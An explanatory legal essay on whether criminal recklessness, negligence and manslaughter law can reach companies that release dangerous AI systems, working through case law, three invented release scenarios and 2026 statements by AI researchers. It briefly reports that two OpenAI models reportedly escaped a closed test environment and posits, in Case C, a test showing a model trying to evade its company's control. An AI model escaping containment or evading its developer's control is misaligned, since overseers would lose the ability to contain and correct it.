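# Reckless endangerment, manslaughter and deterrence: criminal law applied to the release of AI systems

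## What a crime requires, and what it means to release an AI system

Under criminal law, a state forbids certain conduct and punishes people who engage in it. The best-known offences involve deliberate harm, but the criminal law of the United States and of England also punishes some people who meant no harm. For example, a driver who races through a town and kills a pedestrian can go to prison. Legal writers now ask whether the same rules cover people who build an AI system, learn that it may cause someone's death, and make it available anyway. Most of the relevant rules are old and are not about computers.

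### Act and fault

A crime ordinarily has two parts: the act element (*actus reus*), which is what the defendant did, and the fault element (*mens rea*), which is the state of mind or failure of care with which the defendant did it. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the fault element in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). A man hunting deer on a Michigan bombing range had taken three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings and sold them as scrap for $84, thinking the government had abandoned them. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider whether he had acted innocently, reasoning that the taking was enough to presume criminal intent. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that crime generally needs "an evil-meaning mind with an evil-doing hand", and the Court overturned the conviction.

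The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), a model statute on which many US states' criminal codes draw, splits offences more finely, into conduct, circumstances and results. Under the Code, the prosecutor must prove a level of fault (intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence, in descending order of blame) for each material element. If a statute names no level, the prosecutor must show at least recklessness. A company that puts a chatbot online intends to do so, but it does not intend a death. A dispute about whether it is guilty of a homicide offence is therefore mostly about its fault with regard to the death, and proof that the launch was deliberate does not establish that fault.

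Under the Code, failing to act is a crime only if the offence itself covers the omission or some other law imposes a duty to act. A parent has a duty to help their drowning child, for example, but a passer-by usually has no duty to help a drowning stranger. Publishing an AI model is plainly an act, but leaving it online after a warning is harder to classify. A prosecutor who called it an omission would have to find a legal duty to withdraw the model. If the company runs the model as a chatbot, the prosecutor could instead argue that the company acts each time the chatbot answers a user.

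A few offences require no fault. Section 15.10 of New York's Penal Law classes an offence as one of "strict liability" if the conduct alone is enough, or if some material element needs no culpable state of mind. The Supreme Court in *Morissette* traced such offences to the industrial revolution, when factory machinery, faster traffic and the mass distribution of food and drugs let one careless business injure many people. The serious offences most relevant to a lethal AI system (endangerment, manslaughter, murder) all require fault of some kind, even though this history might seem to support strict liability for AI. The *Model Penal Code* confines strict liability to minor violations and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly wanted it.

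### Proof beyond reasonable doubt

The prosecution has to prove all this beyond a reasonable doubt, in both American and English criminal courts. In *In re Winship* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires this standard for every fact necessary to constitute the crime. A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, and the boy faced up to six years in a training school. The judge applied the ordinary civil standard, a "preponderance of the evidence", which means that the allegation is more likely true than not. He conceded that the proof might not satisfy the criminal standard. The Supreme Court held that the criminal standard protects children in such proceedings too. Justice Brennan's main reasons, writing for the Court, were that a convicted person loses liberty and good name, and that the public will not respect criminal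 verdicts if it suspects that innocent people are being convicted.

Justice John Harlan, who agreed with the result, argued that because a court can only form a belief about what probably happened, the choice of a standard of proof reflects how bad a society thinks each kind of mistake would be. Convicting an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one go, whereas in a dispute over money, mistakes in either direction are about equally bad.

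In a criminal case about an AI system, the facts that prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt include what particular people knew or failed to notice when they approved the launch. An internal test report might be more than enough to win a lawsuit for damages and still leave a jury with a reasonable doubt about those facts.

### Crimes, torts and regulatory breaches

A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligently injuring someone, for which the victim can sue and recover damages. The same event is often both a crime and a tort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law*, state officials typically control criminal proceedings, and can prosecute over the victim's objections and take over or drop a case that a private person has begun. A tort claim, by contrast, belongs to the victim.

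Criminal law and tort law also have different purposes. A criminal sentence is typically meant to make the offender worse off. Damages are meant to make the victim whole, and can do so even if the defendant is no poorer, for example because an insurer pays. According to *The Crime/Tort Distinction* (2008), punishment should be proportional to the offender's culpability and the seriousness of the wrong, whereas the normal tort remedy is compensation. A moment's inattention and a callous decision that cause the same injury will therefore usually lead to the same compensation, but they should not lead to the same sentence. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which blurs the distinction, but a guilty verdict also carries a public judgment against the defendant that a finding of tort liability does not carry by itself.

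Regulatory breaches are a separate category. California Senate Bill 53 (2025) requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents, and to avoid materially misleading statements about those risks. A developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek and which carries no prison term or criminal record. The developer may owe the penalty even if its model has hurt no one, because failing to file a report or follow the plan is itself a breach. The statute's duties add to those under other laws, so a company could comply fully and still, in principle, face a charge of manslaughter.

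Four aims recur in arguments about why the state should punish. Desert is the idea that offenders should suffer in proportion to the wrong they did. Public condemnation means declaring, on behalf of the community, that the conduct was wrong. Deterrence means using the threat of punishment to discourage the offender and other people from doing the same thing. Incapacitation means removing the offender's ability to do it again, usually by imprisonment.

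Judges do not have to choose a single purpose of punishment. The US federal statute on the *Imposition of a sentence* lists just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public and rehabilitation. The Sentencing Act 2020, which governs sentencing in England and Wales, has a similar list and adds reparation to people affected by the offence, which is also a purpose of tort law.

### Developers, deployers and users

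An AI system cannot be a defendant. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, note that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so legal responsibility has to rest with individual people or with institutions such as companies. On their account, being a cause of an event is necessary for legal liability but not sufficient. Dozens of engineers, managers and customers may have contributed to something a chatbot wrote, which makes it hard to single out any one of them fairly.

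Three roles matter most. The developer trains the model and decides what tests and safeguards it gets. The deployer uses the model in a product or service, as a bank does when it builds its customer-service chatbot on another company's model. The user types the requests. One company often fills the first two roles by training a model and running its own chatbot on it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, calls such a company an "operator" and stresses that it can both control the model and watch how people use it. A company that can see misuse will find it harder to claim that it did not know about it.

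The guide treats the user who asks an AI system for help with a crime as the easy case, because the user's guilt still depends on the user's own act and intent. In *Generative AI and criminal law*, Panattoni (2025) similarly distinguishes "malicious" interactions, in which somebody uses or designs a system to cause harm on purpose, from "dangerous" ones, in which everyone acts lawfully and harm results anyway. She finds the dangerous ones much harder for criminal law to address. Both categories can apply to a single event. When a terrorist misuses a model that a company published for researchers, the interaction is malicious on the terrorist's part and at most dangerous on the company's.

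### Hosted services, open weights and internal deployment

A developer's options for handling a problem depend on how it has made the model available. A model consists largely of its weights, numbers adjusted during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. With a hosted service, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and the public reaches them through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places release options on a spectrum. At the closed end, outsiders cannot interact with the model at all. More open options include, in order, apps, API access, API access that lets customers adjust the model, and open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4, which anyone can download and run.

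After launch, the host of an AI model can monitor and limit its use, cut off an abuser, improve the safeguards or shut the model down, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The developer can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open release as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release. Anyone with the skill and hardware can fine-tune the copy (train it further on new examples) until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken the safeguards. If the developer later finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, the correction helps only where other people choose to install it.

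None of this makes open release reckless in itself. Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that has a stake in open release because it publishes open models, but the benefits they list are real. Outsiders can audit an open model, hospitals can run one without sending patients' data elsewhere, and researchers can study its inner workings. Also, not everyone who downloads a model can run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose deployment guidance recommends at least 64 linked AI chips.

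A developer can release a model in stages, each with its own decision, and the people who make a later decision may know much more than those who made the first. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service and published the weights eleven days later. OpenAI took 264 days from announcing GPT-2 to publishing the weights of its largest version.

Companies usually deploy an AI system internally before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as the deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) recount in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They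 argue that this stage carries its own risks. Internal models often have access to the company's code and training systems, and staff sometimes work with versions that lack the usual safety filters. California's statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties only, but it separately requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

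### Three invented cases

The following cases are fictional, though each has some basis in fact.

**Case A.** A company develops a general-purpose chatbot and plans to offer it as a hosted service. Its testers run 1,000 conversations in which they pose as suicidal users. In twelve of them, the chatbot encourages suicide. The testers report this to the head of product, and engineers estimate that a proper fix will take two months. The company launches on schedule, with a crisis-line number at the bottom of the screen. Four months later, a 26-year-old man who has talked to the chatbot every night for weeks kills himself. The logs show that in their last conversation, the chatbot encouraged him to do so.

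The test result is plausible. Panattoni cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which listed advice or encouragement for self-harm among the harmful content such models can produce. The question in Case A is whether launching a product with a known, rare and potentially lethal defect is criminal fault when the victim died by suicide.

**Case B.** A second company trains a model and tests whether it helps people plan a mass-casualty weapon. Volunteers who have the model and the internet get much further than volunteers who have only the internet. The company trains the model to refuse such requests. Its engineers warn in writing that a competent programmer could remove the refusals within a day. The company still publishes the weights, citing the benefits to researchers and small businesses. Nine months later, a man with no connection to the company downloads a copy, removes the refusals, builds a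 weapon with the model's help and kills sixty people. The company cannot recall the copies still in circulation.

Lawmakers have considered this danger. California's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. It excludes information publicly accessible in substantially similar form from other sources, which is why the comparison with the internet-only volunteers matters. But that definition governs plans and reports. The question in Case B is whether the company or its managers can be guilty of a homicide offence when the killer was a stranger who acted freely and for his own reasons.

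**Case C.** A third company uses its most capable model yet internally for three months to write code and run experiments, with access to the company's own systems. Tests turn up nothing conclusive. Before launch, five senior employees privately write down the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe that kills thousands of people, either because someone misuses it or the company loses control of it. Their estimates cluster around one in a hundred. The company releases the model as a hosted service without publishing the estimates. Six weeks later, nothing has gone wrong.

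People at real companies have worries of this kind. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who see a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Such worries are not numerical estimates, and the one in a hundred in Case C is a judgment by informed people who have no record of past catastrophes to check it against. The question is whether criminal law can punish the company or its staff for taking such a risk when nobody has been harmed.

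## Intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

None of the companies in Cases A, B and C wanted anyone to die, so a serious charge against them would have to rest on a lesser form of fault. The form depends mainly on what people at the company realised when they approved the release.

### Four levels of fault

American criminal statutes once used words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly". According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, these had no fixed meaning, and the drafters of the *Model Penal Code* urged legislatures to replace them with four ranked terms: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Some states have enacted the same four terms, including New Hampshire in its *General Requirements of Culpability*. In *Stated Culpability Requirements*, England (2022) considers the fault provisions the Code's greatest influence on American criminal law.

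The definitions vary slightly depending on whether the element is conduct, a circumstance or a result. In a homicide case, the result is a death. Suppose a builder clearing out a house tips a bathtub off the roof into an alley, and it kills a man below.

A person acts *purposely* with respect to a result when causing it is his "conscious object". The builder has a grudge against the man, waits for him and aims the tub at his head. The builder acts purposely even if he expects to miss, because purpose depends on what he wants to happen.

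A person acts *knowingly* when he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause the result. This time the builder has no grudge but is in a hurry. He sees the man asleep directly below and tips the tub anyway, though he would be relieved if the man lived.

A person acts *recklessly* when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the result will follow. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in his situation, given what he knew and what he was trying to do. The builder is reckless if he knows that people take a short cut through the alley and tips the tub without looking.

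A person acts *negligently* when he should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but is not, and his failure to see it is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. The builder is negligent if it never occurs to him that anyone might be below, although shoppers have been walking through the alley in plain view all morning.

A builder acts with purpose if he wants the death, and with knowledge if he is practically certain it will happen. A builder who thinks a death is 60% likely is reckless, because 60% is far from practical certainty. A negligent builder, unlike a reckless one, has not noticed the danger. This last distinction matters most for AI developers, since recklessness is the minimum level of fault for many serious offences. Proof of a higher level always satisfies a requirement for a lower one.

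### How English law came to require awareness

English judges now draw much the same line between recklessness and negligence, but they took almost fifty years to settle on it. In *Regina v. Cunningham* (1957), a man tore a gas meter off a cellar wall to steal the eight shillings inside and did not turn off the gas at a nearby stop tap. Gas seeped through the wall and partially asphyxiated Mrs Wade, who was asleep next door. The offence required him to have acted "maliciously", and the trial judge told the jury that this meant "wicked". The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction. Stealing the meter was wicked, but the jury should have decided whether Cunningham had foreseen that someone might be hurt and had gone ahead anyway.

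The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, took a broader view in *R v Caldwell*, reported in 1982. A drunk man had set fire to the hotel where he worked while guests were inside. By three to two, the judges held that, under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person is reckless if his act creates an obvious risk of damage and he either recognises the risk and carries on or gives it no thought. Lord Diplock gave the majority's reasons, which the House of Lords later reviewed in *R v Savage* (1991). He thought that someone who does not bother to consider a danger is no less blameworthy than someone who sees it and takes the chance. He also doubted that a jury could tell the two apart, because only the defendant knows what he was thinking, and even he may not remember once he is sober. Lord Edmund-Davies, dissenting, argued that if a defendant says the risk never occurred to him, a jury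 should not convict him of recklessness merely because it should have.

For two decades, English law defined recklessness differently for fires and for injuries. In *Savage*, the House of Lords confirmed that a defendant charged with maliciously wounding someone must actually have foreseen some physical harm. A companion appeal concerned Philip Parmenter, who had injured his baby son and said he had not realised that his way of handling the child would do so. The trial judge told the jury it was enough that he "should have foreseen" some harm. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions for the more serious injury offence because jurors would naturally have taken those words to mean that he ought to have foreseen harm, whether or not he did.

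The *Caldwell* test produced its worst results with children. In *R v G*, two boys aged 11 and 12 lit newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the fire would burn itself out. It spread to the shop and caused more than £1 million of damage. Under *Caldwell* they were guilty if the risk would have been obvious to an ordinary adult. In 2003 the House of Lords quashed their convictions and overruled *Caldwell*. A defendant is now reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances he knows of, to take that risk (e-lawresources, *R v G & R*). Crosby (2008) wanted a test that took account of what the particular defendant was capable of foreseeing, without going back to *Caldwell*.

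The English test for recklessness is easier to satisfy than the American one in one respect, because the risk does not have to be "substantial". England also has the offence of gross negligence manslaughter, for which prosecutors need not prove that the defendant was aware of the risk.

Lord Diplock's worry about proof is much weaker when the defendant is a company. He was thinking of people in a drunken rage, whose thoughts leave no record. A company preparing a launch produces test reports, emails and minutes, so a jury considering the release of an AI system may have better evidence of what people realised than a jury in an arson case does.

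### Accepting a death and trusting that it will not happen

Many legal systems in continental Europe have no exact equivalent of recklessness, according to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020). In these systems, someone who foresees a result as virtually certain intends it even if he does not want it, much as under the English idea of oblique intent. They often add a weaker form of intent, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees that harm is possible and is indifferent to whether it happens. Someone who foresees the same harm but believes it will not happen is guilty only of conscious negligence.

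Under Article 12 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), a person acts wilfully if he regards the result as possible and accepts it. A Swiss court can therefore treat the killing as wilful if the builder thinks "if someone's down there, too bad", but he is only negligent if he thinks "nobody comes through at this hour". In England and under the *Model Penal Code*, he may be reckless in both cases because he is aware of the risk. Lord Diplock noted that even under the narrow *Cunningham* test, a man who saw the danger and trusted to luck had acted maliciously.

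Italian prosecutors tried to prove *dolus eventualis* against Harald Espenhahn, chief executive of ThyssenKrupp's Italian division, after a fire killed seven workers at the company's Turin steel plant in 2007. The workers' colleagues had found the fire extinguishers empty, according to Filodiritto's *The Thyssen accident Court case*. The prosecutors alleged that Espenhahn had accepted the possibility of deaths, and they charged five other managers with negligence aggravated by foresight. The trial court sentenced Espenhahn to 16 and a half years for homicide. The news agency ANSA (2014) described this as one of the first such convictions of a senior official over workplace deaths in Italy.

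The appeal court decided that Espenhahn's fault was conscious negligence and reduced his sentence to ten years. After further appeals the sentence was nine years and eight months, which Italy's highest court upheld in 2016. *Business and Human Rights*, by the human rights federation FIDH, reports a finding that Espenhahn had knowingly understated the danger of fire in the plant's official risk assessment to avoid having to take precautions. The courts still did not conclude that he had accepted the deaths.

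An AI executive who privately wrote "some users will die, and I accept that in order to be first" would face much more serious criminal liability in Switzerland than one who trusted the safety team to find a fix in time. An American or English court would treat both executives as aware of the risk, though the memo might make the first one's conduct look much worse.

### What a developer must have foreseen

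The defendant's fault must relate to the harm charged. An executive who foresees only that a chatbot will insult people or leak their data is not reckless about a death. Nineteenth-century English judges developed this rule in cases collected in the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Regina v. Cunningham*. In *Pembliton*, a man threw a stone at people he had been fighting and broke a window. His intention to injure people did not count as an intention to damage property. In *Latimer*, a man aimed a blow at one person and struck a woman instead. His intention carried over because she suffered the kind of harm he had meant to inflict.

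The defendant therefore needs to foresee the kind of harm but not the particular victim. It is no defence that the head of product in Case A had never heard of the 26-year-old man. For English offences of malicious injury, the defendant also need not foresee how serious the harm will be, since *Savage* confirmed that foresight of some minor physical harm is enough. It is less clear how a court would rule if a company had worried about terrorists misusing its model and the model then killed people by giving bad medical advice. The company foresaw deaths, but the danger it disregarded was not the one that caused them.

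Just Security suggests that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers from charges that require knowledge or wilfulness. Erdélyi and Erdélyi likewise argue that some AI failures are too complex to be foreseeable in the legal sense. One of their examples is a system trained to tell huskies from wolves that had learned to detect snow instead, because every wolf in its training pictures was standing in snow. These arguments help a developer whose model fails in a way nobody had imagined, but they are of little use to a company whose testers have already seen the failure. The makers of the chatbot in Case A had good reason to expect the kind of sentence it wrote, even though nobody could have predicted the exact words.

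A developer who sincerely believes that the risk is negligible is not reckless in England or under the Code, however wrong the belief is. Under section 2.04 of the Code, a mistake is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. A developer whose mistake was grossly careless is still negligent, and a jury may not believe that he was sincere. The mistake also has to be about the danger. An executive who agrees that the model may well kill people but thinks the benefits are worth it has admitted being aware of the risk, and the court will judge for itself whether the risk was justified. Believing that the launch was legal is ordinarily no defence either, but the Code makes an exception for people who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law, such as a grant of permission, that later proved to be wrong.

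Defendants seldom admit they saw a danger, so prosecutors usually rely on evidence of warnings. Just Security describes two well-known American cases. A jury convicted Marjorie Knoller after her dogs killed a neighbour in San Francisco. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents, and several people had advised her to muzzle or train them. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Pinto, alleging that executives had known about the defective fuel tank and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Company records can establish that a company knew about a danger without persuading jurors that its response was criminal.

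*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts also examine the AI system itself, treating its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care and its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight. The first proxy is useful, since a filter for conversations about suicide is good evidence that someone at the company had thought about suicide. The second is much less convincing in a criminal case. A model's capacity to predict an outcome does not show that anyone at the company foresaw it, and under *R v G* the prosecutor must prove that a person did.

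### Choosing not to find out

A company can try to avoid awareness of a risk by not testing for it. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact that he suspects is true can count as knowing it. Under section 2.02(7) of the Code, which does not mention deliberate avoidance, a person counts as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not.

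Suppose the head of product in Case A has read dozens of complaints that a trial version of the chatbot encouraged self-harm. He cancels the suicide tests and tells a colleague he would rather not have a number in writing. A court can treat him as knowing that the chatbot is defective under the doctrine of wilful blindness, because he is aware of a high probability that it is. He would still not be guilty of knowingly killing anyone, because the doctrine covers only knowledge of an existing fact, here the defect, and knowledge of a future death requires practical certainty. Prosecutors alleging recklessness might not need the doctrine, because a man who suspects a lethal defect and chooses not to investigate is already conscious of a risk.

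If the danger of suicide had never occurred to the defendant, he would not be wilfully blind, and a prosecutor could prove negligence at most. A company that tests thoroughly therefore creates evidence against itself that a less curious competitor never has to disclose, which may give companies a reason not to test.

### What developers have put on record

AI companies and their staff have said a great deal in public about the dangers of their products. Some of these statements appear in technical documents, such as OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's periodic risk reports, while others are much more dramatic.

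In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, Fox Business reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, aligned with human intentions. He also wrote that the risk from present models was low, as the company's latest risk report had concluded, and that he was worried about superintelligence produced by AI that improves itself.

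Other prominent people have given similar figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, puts the chance of human extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk puts it at up to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI going very badly at 25%. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Shortly before, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment.

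The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, reads such statements as an admission that employees are building what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction, probably cannot prevent an accident with it, and have no interest in stopping. He quotes another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. That remark would help a prosecutor because senior employees approve releases. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon claims that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, which would give the prosecutor a reason to demand their internal messages.

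A defence lawyer would cite the same statements as evidence of candour and care, since people who publicize a danger and ask the government to help slow the work down do not look indifferent to it. But the statements still show that the developer was aware of the risk, just as a builder who shouts "this could kill someone!" before letting go of the tub proves that he saw the danger. Publicity and requests for regulation are relevant to whether a developer disregarded the risk, and to how far its conduct fell below that of a law-abiding person.

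The defence would do better to argue that Hubinger was describing a different risk. Under the Code, the risk must be that the defendant's own conduct will cause the harm. Hubinger's figure covers AI in general, from any developer, over ten years, and mostly concerns systems that do not exist yet. In a prosecution over a model on sale in September 2026, his post would be evidence that he thought the relevant risk was low. That would still mean he recognised some risk, which might matter under the English test, but it falls far short of a confession. If Anthropic later released a self-improving system of the kind he described, still without a plan for controlling it, Hubinger would find it very hard to say that he had not thought of the danger. Whether his awareness counts as the company's is a separate question.

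Many people interpreted the post more cynically. Axios reports that some saw it as a communications blunder and others as fear marketing ahead of a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The marketing theory would help the defence, because a sales pitch that nobody at the company believes is not evidence that the company was aware of the risk. Coxon insisted that the post was not a marketing stunt.

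Test results are likely to matter more in court than any of these estimates. A report that a product did a particular dangerous thing twelve times in 1,000 conversations concerns the system and the harm at issue in the case, and its date and list of recipients show who was sent it and when.

### Sorting the three cases

The head of product in Case A was probably reckless, if the risk was unjustifiable. He had the test report, which identified the harm that later occurred. A prosecutor might try to prove knowledge by pointing to the number of users. If suicidal people have 100,000 conversations with the chatbot, a rate of 12 in 1,000 implies about 1,200 conversations in which it encourages suicide. But he could be practically certain that this would happen without being practically certain that anyone would die as a result. Even if a death somewhere among so many users were very likely, calling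 this a knowing killing would be hard to defend. The builders of a long tunnel may expect from experience that a worker will die, but nobody accuses them of knowingly killing him. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger if the company had already linked several deaths to the defect and forecast more.

His fault would drop to negligence if he had received the report but not read it and had no other reason to suspect a problem, or if he had honestly but very carelessly dismissed the twelve conversations as a fault in the test. If engineers had fixed the chatbot and retested it thoroughly, there might be no criminal fault at all. The size of the retest would matter, because if the true rate were still 3 in 1,000, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 conversations.

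In Case B the managers had both the results of the weapons test and the engineers' warning about the refusals. They were aware that publishing the weights might lead to deaths, so the starting point is again recklessness. They did not know the killer, and nothing made an attack practically certain. If he had emailed them before the release, describing his plan and asking when he could download the model, and they had believed him, they would have been much closer to knowledge. If the engineers' warning had never reached the people who decided, and those people sincerely thought that the refusals would hold, they would have been negligent at most. If a trial had shown that the volunteers with the model did no better than the others, the managers might not even have been negligent, because they would have had good reason to think that the model added little to the danger.

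Case C is the hardest to classify. Unlike Hubinger, the five senior employees were estimating the danger from the model their company was about to release, so they were aware of a risk, which is all the awareness that English law requires. The Code also requires the risk to be substantial, and a jury would have to decide whether one in a hundred is enough when thousands of lives are at stake. In Switzerland the outcome would depend on whether they were willing to accept the catastrophe if it happened or trusted that it would not, and someone who put the chance at one in a hundred could plausibly claim the latter.

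Recklessness would be much easier to prove if a test had conclusively shown that the model was trying to evade the company's control, or if one of the five had called the estimate optimistic in an email. If the estimates had been about the model's successors, or if the five had written them as guesses in a workshop exercise without believing them, the evidence that they were aware of the risk would largely disappear. None of the five would come close to knowledge in any of these versions, because knowledge requires practical certainty that the catastrophe will happen, and someone who puts its chance at 1% is far from certain.

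## When taking a risk is unjustifiable

Under the *Model Penal Code*, taking a known risk is reckless only if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable, and disregarding it is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act. A heart surgeon knows that some of her patients will die on the operating table, and an engineer who designs a motorway can predict from national statistics that drivers will die on it, but neither is a criminal for doing this work.

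### How likely the harm must be

On the last day of the 1997 ski season at Vail, Colorado, Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer, skied straight down a bumpy slope, out of control. He flew off a knoll and hit another skier, Allen Cobb, who died of a fractured skull. Two lower courts rejected a charge of reckless manslaughter, the second because it thought a risk of death was substantial only if death was more likely than not. The Colorado Supreme Court disagreed in *People v. Hall* (2000) and sent Hall to trial. It held that a risk can be substantial when the chance of harm is well below 50%, and that courts must consider how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. If a man loads one bullet into a revolver, points it at someone's head and pulls the trigger, the risk is substantial even though the chance of death is no more than one in six. The jury convicted Hall of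 the lesser offence of criminally negligent homicide, and the Colorado Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in *People v. Hall* (2002).

One in six is still a much higher chance than the one in a hundred in Case C. Simons (2022), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, considers two ways of reading "substantial". It could mean a fixed minimum, say 5%, whatever the harm. Or it could mean a sliding scale, so that a 1% risk of death is substantial but a 1% risk of injury is not, and an even smaller risk is enough if the defendant had no good reason to take it. The Code's official commentary leaves the question open, although one footnote supports the sliding scale. *Hall* also supports it, at least for the gravity of the harm, but the Colorado judges were comparing death with minor injury and did not decide whether a small chance of killing thousands is more substantial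 than the same chance of killing one person.

English prosecutors can largely avoid this problem because English law does not require the risk to be substantial. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in other jurisdictions*, English judges have sometimes described the risk as "significant" or "likely" and sometimes as merely "possible".

The Colorado judges also said that a court must look at the specific things the defendant did. Installing a heater is ordinarily safe, but they cited a Connecticut case in which a man created a substantial risk of a fatal fire by wiring a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit, among other mistakes. A prosecutor's charge in Case A would therefore specify that the company launched its chatbot two months before a fix was due, even though the chatbot had encouraged suicide in twelve of 1,000 test conversations.

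Courts have disagreed about how to treat defendants who knew of a danger but thought it was tiny. Simons describes a New York man who claimed he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab the person harmlessly. He put three knives and a hatchet into a man's chest and killed him. The state's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him of negligent homicide instead of reckless manslaughter. A Texas court upheld a reckless manslaughter verdict over a "quick-draw" game with a loaded gun, and apparently thought it irrelevant whether the defendant had considered the risk minimal. An executive who read an AI system's test results and released it, feeling sure the safeguards would hold, might be negligent in one state and reckless in another.

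### How courts weigh the benefits

A surgeon may perform an operation that has a 75% chance of killing the patient if the patient will certainly die without it. The Colorado judges adapted this example from the *Model Penal Code*'s drafters. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* gives the drafters' version, in which the surgeon must reasonably think that the patient has "no other, safer chance". AI companies will often struggle to meet this condition, because they can usually get much of the same benefit by waiting or by releasing the model to fewer people.

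Benefits also explain why the law tolerates some deaths that are statistically almost certain. Helmreich and Pritchard note that airlines, hospitals and mass-market medicine cannot operate without, on rare occasions, killing people, and do not consider them negligent for that. A chatbot that answers medical questions for 100 million people may be similar. It will probably contribute to some deaths and prevent others, and a court that counted only the deaths it contributed to would have to condemn every hospital as well.

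It is less clear whether a defendant can rely on benefits he was not thinking about. According to Simons's *Retributivism Refined*, the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan hold that a person is reckless if the risks he believes he is taking are clearly unjustifiable in light of his own reasons for taking them. On that view, an executive who rushed out a model only to beat a competitor's launch could not defend himself by pointing to the cancer research it later made possible. The Code requires jurors to consider the purpose of the conduct, which lends some support to this view.

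The drafters admitted that they could not tell jurors exactly how to strike the balance. They wrote that the jury must ultimately decide whether the conduct "should be condemned". But they required a gross deviation from proper conduct, which the Colorado judges contrasted with the ordinary carelessness for which a defendant only owes damages.

### The cost-benefit formula

American civil courts have a more precise test of carelessness, which comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbour, drifted onto a tanker's propeller and sank. Tugs with pumps could have saved her, but her attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate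 precautions (B). The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

For example, if a barge has a 1% chance of causing $50,000 of damage, the expected loss is $500, and the owner should take any precaution that would prevent the damage for less than $500.

Applying the formula to deaths requires putting a price on a life, say $10 million. A release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people causes 10 expected deaths, a loss of $100 million. The developer should therefore spend $20 million on a precaution that eliminates the risk, but need not spend that much on one that eliminates only a tenth of it, because that would save one expected life, worth $10 million.

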